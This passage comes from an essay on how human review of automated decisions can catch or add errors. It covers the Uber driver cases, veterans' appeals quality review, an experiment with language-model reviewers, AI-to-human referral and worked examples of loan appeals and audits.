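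The main question in the case was whether the decisions were "solely" automated under the GDPR, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description and found that the human intervention had been meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff's checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose members assisted the drivers.

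The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the team in Krakow had actually done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court found that Uber, which had the burden of proof, hadn't shown that the staff did more than approve every signal without thinking, but it did not find that this was all they had done.

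The court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. It also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold what the drivers needed to understand the decisions, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) explains. The ruling didn't settle whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

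In a later case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, saying the company had suspended or closed accounts without human involvement. The French regulator CNIL received the original complaint, and its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings.

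Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. Uber says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent closures, and that it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Even if all of this is true, a driver could lose his income before anyone had looked at his case, and a later review by even the most independent person in the company wouldn't give him back those days.

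People may also trust nominal review more than they should. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 people scenarios in which a city looked for illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered a human working with software more able and more benevolent than software alone. They were judging a description, so they couldn't know whether the human ever changed anything.

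Reviewers can also examine decisions closely without improving them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. Veterans can challenge its decisions in a federal court, which often remands cases, sending them back to the Board to decide again. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Staff lawyers read each draft and, if they found a legal error, wrote to the judge, who could then correct it before the decision went out.

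Because the selection was random, the drafts that went to the lawyers should have been much like the ones that didn't. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares what later happened to the two groups, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed or remanded the decisions, and with so many cases, a lack of data can't explain the result.

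They blame the way the Board measured success. It used the same reviews to report how accurate its decisions were, so every error the lawyers recorded made the Board look worse. The lawyers were separate from the judges whose drafts they read, but they worked for the Board, whose score depended on their findings. Humans made these decisions, but an insurer that reports its quality team's findings as the accuracy of its software would create the same conflict.

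### Limiting reviewers to errors they can document

Independence doesn't make a reviewer competent, and a reviewer with the power to change anything can spoil correct decisions. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, studies this by having one language model propose a decision and another review it. In one setup, which Ali calls broad override, the reviewer's recommendation always takes effect. In the other, an evidence gate, it takes effect only if the reviewer fills in a record showing that the proposal breaks a binding rule and that the replacement doesn't. A program checks the figures in the record against the facts of the task.

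Each task has seven options. In one set, the models must choose the policy that suits everyone best among those that come close enough to what a protected group wants. In the other, they must choose the group of public projects with the greatest total benefit among those that stay within a budget and serve enough people in a protected group. Ali gave the reviewers 96 tasks of each type, each with three different starting proposals: a correct one, one that broke the binding rule, and one that was permissible but not the best.

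He applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference comes from the reviewer's power, not from what the reviewer wrote. The table shows how many percentage points the gate added to or subtracted from the share of tasks that ended with the best option.

| Task | Reviewing model | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal was allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
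| Policy | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

With full power, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals with something worse. The gate prevented all of these replacements and allowed almost all repairs of proposals that broke the rule. But it also stopped the reviewers from improving permissible proposals, which both models did well on the project tasks. Ali points out that the signs in the first and last columns follow from the rules, since the gate never lets a reviewer change a permissible proposal. The experiment's contribution is to measure how large the effects are.

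Whether the gate helps overall depends on what the reviewer is given. If *π* is the share of proposals of each type and *δ* is the gate's effect on that type, its total effect is

*π*₁*δ*₁ + *π*₂*δ*₂ + *π*₃*δ*₃

where 1 stands for correct proposals, 2 for those that break the rule and 3 for those that are allowed but not best. Among project proposals that break no rule, the gate comes out ahead with Qwen reviewing if more than 46% are correct, and with Mistral if more than 68% are.

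Ali also tried telling the reviewers that they could keep a proposal, replace it or pass it on. In a smaller test, Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced every correct proposal. Because the same instruction made Qwen cautious but did not restrain Mistral, rewording a reviewer's options is a poor substitute for limiting the reviewer's power.

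Ali tested two small models and no humans, on artificial tasks where a program could always establish the right answer. A human reviewer would probably not replace 85 of 96 correct decisions, and she might notice things the records have no field for. But the trade-off applies to any reviewer, because a limit on what she may change restricts both her corrections and her mistakes. Strict review in the school experiment set such a limit by allowing only one ground for appeal.

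Suppose a human reviewer at the householder's insurer, using her own judgement, reverses 80% of wrongful refusals and 10% of correct ones. Suppose that under a stricter rule, which requires her to point to a policy clause and a document that contradict the refusal, she reverses 50% and 1%. If she checks 1,000 refusals of which 100 are wrong, using her own judgement leaves 110 errors, more than the original 100, while the stricter rule leaves 59. If she hears 1,000 appeals of which 500 are justified, using her own judgement leaves 150 errors and the stricter rule leaves 255. An insurer could therefore have good reason to apply the stricter rule to staff who check refusals at random and give more freedom to those who hear appeals, provided that people with good cases are the ones who appeal.

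## Competing proposals for who should trigger review

How much good a reviewer can do depends on which decisions reach her. One proposal lets the people affected choose by appealing, and another has the software refer low-confidence cases. Critics of both would rather check the system as a whole, partly by reviewing randomly selected cases. Others would keep appeals but give the people appealing better evidence and more help.

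### Humans only on appeal

*How AI Can Learn From the Law*, an article mostly about medicine, proposes that software make the first decision and that human experts review a case only if someone appeals. Organisations now make too many automated decisions for experts to check them all, but the public doesn't want to give up expert judgement. Appeals let experts spend their time on the few decisions that people dispute. Experts can also use moral or clinical reasoning, and consider facts that the software never received because they are hard to put into numbers.

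In organ allocation, one of the article's examples, software might rank a patient low because he missed several appointments. The patient knows that the clinic had moved without telling him, and a doctor who hears this on appeal can raise his rank. She would not have learned it by rereading the files of everyone on the waiting list.

But a patient the software ranks too high won't appeal, and the people he overtakes don't know it happened. A patient the software wrongly marks as safe to send home may be glad to go. In the courts that the article takes as its model, there would usually be an opposing party who could object.

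The other problem is that some people are more likely to appeal than others. In an essay for Psyche, the legal scholar Aziz Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 and estimated grades partly from each school's past results. Students could not appeal against the predictive part of the estimate, and Huq argues that letting them do so might have made matters worse. If the estimates favoured wealthier schools, students at those schools would probably also have been the ones to challenge low grades, and nobody would have challenged the high ones.

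A made-up example shows how this could happen. A rich school and a poor school have 100 students each. The software sets 20 grades too high and 10 too low at the rich school, and 5 too high and 25 too low at the poor school. Eight of the 10 students whose grades were too low at the rich school appeal and win, as do 5 of the 25 at the poor school. Total errors fall from 60 to 47. But the rich school now has 18 more inflated grades than deflated ones, up from 10, while the poor school has 15 more deflated grades than inflated ones, down from 20. The gap between the schools has grown from 30 to 33. If 15 more families at the rich school win appeals against grades that were correct, total errors rise to 62, more than the original 60.

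Huq gives no figures on who appeals, but Cook County's property tax records support part of his argument, since owners in the richest areas appealed far more often than those in the poorest. The records also suggest that appeals can favour the better-off without cancelling the benefits of a better system.

### Referral when the software is unsure

Referral doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, tested which cases software should pass to people. (They are a different team from the Agarwal and colleagues at Meta who wrote about counting reversals.)

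Researchers asked people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. An AI model, GPT-4o without internet access, first estimated the chance that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

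In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for each of 30 statements before they answered. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. If the AI's estimate is *x*, following it gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The software should therefore decide alone when

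max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

where *V*(*x*) is how often people are right after seeing that estimate. At an estimate of 50%, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. At 24%, calling every statement false would have been right 76% of the time, but people managed only about 73%. The best rule was to automate estimates below 33% or above 69% and send the rest to people.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues tried five policies on 2,000 new participants.

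| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the cases they get | 74.7% |
| People, in every case | One of three levels of estimate | 72.5% |
| People, in every case | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, in every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |

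Letting the AI handle cases where its confidence was high improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people its estimate in every case, and saved more than half of their time. Showing people the estimate in the remaining cases made almost no difference, so an organisation worried about reviewers copying the AI could hide its estimate in those cases.

Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite among professional radiologists, who assessed their own information roughly accurately but gave the AI's too little weight. A correction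 that works for one group may therefore not work for the other.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the first-stage data on how people respond to AI estimates to predict results with a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. They estimated that the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%, but would improve accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Having people decide every case with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

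Even a perfectly calibrated system gets about one in twenty of the cases it marks as 95% certain wrong, and referral would not send any of those to a person. By a rough calculation from the published figures, statements the AI handled alone accounted for fewer than half of the remaining errors in the original experiment, but would account for more than half with the better model. Some of these may not be real errors. When the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. As the software improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but people also see fewer of them.

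The researchers could calibrate the AI because they knew which statements were true. A lender knows whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it can't use repayment records to detect when its software is confidently wrong about the people it refuses. The experiment also can't measure what an applicant could add, because no one in it had a stake in a statement or knew a private fact about it.

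### Checking the system instead of the case

Some critics think that relying on a person to catch errors one case at a time is the wrong approach. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. These policies typically let a government use an algorithm if a person has some control over the final decision. Based on research on how people use algorithms, Green concludes that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. He adds that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for its errors to junior staff.

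Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green would not ban algorithms or remove human oversight, but adding a human would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated basic rights or was unsuited to the task.

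Under such a rule, the Australian department behind Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging before sending any debt notices, and it would have struggled to explain its own 2014 analysis of averaged debts. But officials who withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman might have withheld that analysis too, so someone outside the agency needs the power to check its evidence.

Green's criticism applies less directly to appeals. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces its result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. An appeal reviewer comes in later and may have new evidence from the person affected.

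Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, challenges the individual right. People design the software and choose its training data, so almost every decision involves humans. The right must therefore be narrower, requiring a human to exercise judgement after the software has classified a particular person. Huq considers several reasons for this requirement and finds none of them good enough.

One consideration is accuracy, which US courts have generally treated as a property of a whole process, without giving each person a right to a correct result. Huq argues that software will often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that either can do. He cites a study which estimated that following software's forecasts in domestic violence cases could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that others doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular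 person. He also accepts that current software is poorly suited to questions about causes or values. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his preference as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans."

Another reason is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq looks for this interest in American criminal law, where defendants may choose a lawyer or represent themselves. He thinks the law mainly protects the choice of who speaks for the defendant, since even people who represent themselves must follow rules they may barely understand. But he admits he has no complete answer to the view that if the state wants its citizens' allegiance, it owes them a part in its legal decisions.

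Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to watch a busy stranger go through her failings, and the stranger may dislike her. Some people would rather have a machine do it. He doesn't think a human is necessarily the best source of an explanation either, since other software may explain a complex model better.

In the Psyche essay, Huq proposes a right to be judged by a well-calibrated system. A mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this right. The auditors would ask how often the system is wrong, who suffers from its errors, and whether its designers could have done better with the available technology. The audit would not depend on which families had the time or confidence to complain.

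Solove and Matsumi (2024) are less willing to leave decisions to software. They argue that judging people involves moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and perhaps never will, and that automation gives too much weight to what is easy to count. Yet they agree that humans often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output. Their objection therefore supports keeping some decisions away from software from the start more than it supports adding a reviewer afterwards.

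A rule that works well on average can also serve a particular person badly. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging such rules by how well they account for the individual, how uncertain their predictions about that person are, and how much harm a mistake would do. A lender's model might correctly classify most people who have just changed careers as risky borrowers but misclassify a woman who left one secure job for another. An audit could confirm that the model is well calibrated without correcting the decision about her.

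Audits are also slow. A wrongly refused applicant outside the sample benefits only if the auditors find a fault and the lender reopens every similar case, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. Michigan's refunds came years after many of the accusations, and someone who needs a loan to repair the van she works from can't wait that long.

Huq's case seems stronger against using individual review as the main check on a system than against keeping it as a remedy for individual mistakes. He argues that software makes fewer mistakes on average, but that doesn't help an applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly, and she may be the only person who knows about the error.

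### Better evidence for appellants

People can know that a decision is wrong without being able to prove it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) begins with a woman whom a lender refuses because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". The law may treat that as an adequate explanation, but she still can't check whether the lender's figures are right, find out whether different figures would change the decision, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

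Stewart proposes a right to test the software without first filing a lawsuit. A loan applicant could submit altered inputs, such as a lower debt, and see whether the result changes, while the lender keeps the model secret. For the most consequential decisions, a licensed representative would run the tests.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Of the finished cases, people who obtained at least partial evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. In six cases, people had full access to the evidence and still lost, because US law largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

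We can infer little from this large gap about what a right to evidence would achieve. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains much of it, and the definitions probably widen it too. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software, and as having none if their claims stayed general, so people with better cases would tend to land in the first group. The collection also included regulators' formal findings and settlements above $50,000, which counted as successes by definition. One person coded all the cases.

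What kind of evidence should reverse a refusal? Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the way a lender decides. It approves a loan when

*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

where *x̃* is the information it holds about the applicant, *p̂* is the model's estimate of the chance that someone with that information will repay, and *τ* is the lowest chance the lender accepts. A wrong refusal can come from the model, from the information or from something the information leaves out.

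Common explanation tools don't locate the error well enough. Suppose a tool indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That is odd, and suggests that the model is wrong about some people like her. It doesn't establish that the model is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would oblige a lender to think again by its own standards:

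- Other models, just as accurate and just as well supported, would have approved her.
- The lender has a fact wrong, and correcting it would change the answer.
- The lender overlooked a fact that outweighs the rest, such as a guarantee from someone with ample savings.

They argue that the GDPR already gives people in the EU rights to these kinds of evidence. The second kind is the easiest to use, because a payslip can settle the matter. The first could lead the lender to accept more risk than it intended, if refused applicants can win whenever an equally good model would have accepted them and nobody contests approvals that an equally good model would have refused. A lender could avoid this by comparing several models for every applicant before it decides.

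A right to test the software could also encourage applicants to lie. One who learns that a stated income of $41,000 turns a refusal into an approval may be tempted to state that income next time. Checking the income against pay records would limit this, but lies about facts that a lender can't easily verify, such as the purpose of the loan, are harder to prevent. People who are comfortable with forms and computers are also likely to use the right most, so on its own it could widen the gap in who appeals.

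### Free help, simpler notices and automatic appeal

Free advisers, reminders and simpler notices might narrow that gap, provided they bring in people with good cases who would otherwise not have asked for review. Huq calls the link between legal representation and results complex and cites a randomised study by Greiner and colleagues in a Massachusetts district court. The study tested "unbundled" legal assistance, in which a lawyer handles only part of a case. A trial of people who already have a court case can show whether help changes their results, but not whether it would persuade others to start one.

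To find that out, researchers would have to offer people help as soon as they are refused. Suppose a lender sends 1,000 refused applicants its usual letter, and 50 appeal and 25 win. It sends another 1,000, chosen at random, a plainer letter with a free adviser's phone number, and 150 appeal and 60 win. The help led to 100 more appeals and 35 more reversals, though it could look wasteful if judged only by the overturn rate, which fell from 50% to 40%.

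Even then, the lender wouldn't know whether the adviser had brought in new people with good cases or helped people who would have appealed anyway to win. Testing the letter and the adviser separately would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers should also report the incomes, languages and ages of the people who appeal in each group. If the extra appeals come mostly from well-paid graduates, the help has corrected errors but made the use of appeals less equal.

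Under automatic appeal, people don't have to ask for a review. Medicare Advantage's second stage of review works this way. A lender could send every refusal to a human reviewer. No applicant would miss a review because of a confusing letter, but the reviewer would see many correct refusals and hear nothing from most applicants.

### The proposals applied to the same 10,000 loans

Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 applications and makes 600 errors, refusing 200 people it should have accepted and accepting 400 it should have refused. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see but also reverse 5% of the right ones. All the numbers are invented, including how many errors each method brings to the reviewers.

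| Method | Reviews | Errors among them | Corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeals | 100 | 60 | 48 | 2 | 554 |
| Appeals with evidence and help | 300 | 140 | 112 | 8 | 496 |
| Automatic appeal of every refusal | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 90 | 530 |
| Referral of the least certain cases | 1,000 | 240 | 192 | 38 | 446 |
| Random selection | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | 47 | 599 |

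Ordinary appeals remove the most errors per review, 46 for every 100, compared with 35 for appeals with help and 15 for referral. But they leave more wrongful refusals in place than any other method except random selection. None of the three kinds of appeal corrects any of the 400 bad loans.

Referral removes the most errors here because errors are more common among the cases the software rates as least certain. If the 1,000 least certain cases contained only 60 errors, referral would do no better than random selection.

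Random selection removes almost no errors on balance, so its value depends on what the lender does with the results. If the lender uses them to find a fault that causes a quarter of the errors, fixing it removes 150 errors, nearly as many as referral does, and prevents similar errors in later decisions.

Automatic appeal corrects more wrongful refusals than helping people to appeal, but it leaves more errors overall and needs almost seven times as many reviews. Whether automatic appeal is worthwhile depends partly on how bad a wrongful refusal is, so it looks better for a benefit that someone lives on than for a store card.

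The methods also differ in how easily someone can exploit them. If appeals are free, people have little reason not to file hopeless ones. Under referral, the lender decides which cases count as unsure, and can save money by counting fewer of them. The lender can also undermine a random check by taking more care over the sampled files than the others, or by letting staff choose "random" cases that look tidy. An outside auditor can prevent both of these problems with random checks by drawing the sample after the decisions have gone out.

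Referral can also affect groups differently. Software's predictions are often less certain for people with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent immigrants. More of them would get a human decision and have to wait for it.

### One refused loan

A lender could combine these methods. Suppose a nurse applies for a $12,000 loan to replace her car. The company that supplies the lender's income data has recorded one month of her pay as a full quarter's, so her income appears to be a third of what it is. The software puts her chance of repaying at 55%, below the 90% the lender requires.

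If the estimate had been close to 90%, the software would have passed her file to a loan officer before anyone refused her. Her estimate of 55% is far enough from 90% that the software refuses her at once.

The refusal letter states in large type, before the legal wording, what income the lender used. It explains how to correct a mistake, gives the number of a free adviser and links to a page where the applicant can test other figures. She enters her real income and the estimate rises to 94%. She sends two payslips and asks for a review. If she had started the form but not finished it, the lender would have sent her a reminder.

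A reviewer who had no part in the refusal reads the payslips before looking at the software's estimate, then approves the loan and records the cause as wrong income data. Because of that record, the lender must search for other applicants whose income data was also wrong and reopen their cases, whether or not they have complained. Some of them may have received loans they can't afford, if the supplier also made the opposite mistake and recorded a quarter's pay as a month's.

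The nurse might also have thrown the letter away. Suppose the same fault causes 150 wrongful refusals a month, nobody appeals, and an outside auditor checks a random 2% of all refusals. The nurse has a 2% chance of being in the sample, but the chance that it includes at least one of the 150 is about 95%. The auditor must compare the income in the lender's file with the applicant's own pay records, because anyone who only rereads the file will see the same wrong figure and agree with the refusal.
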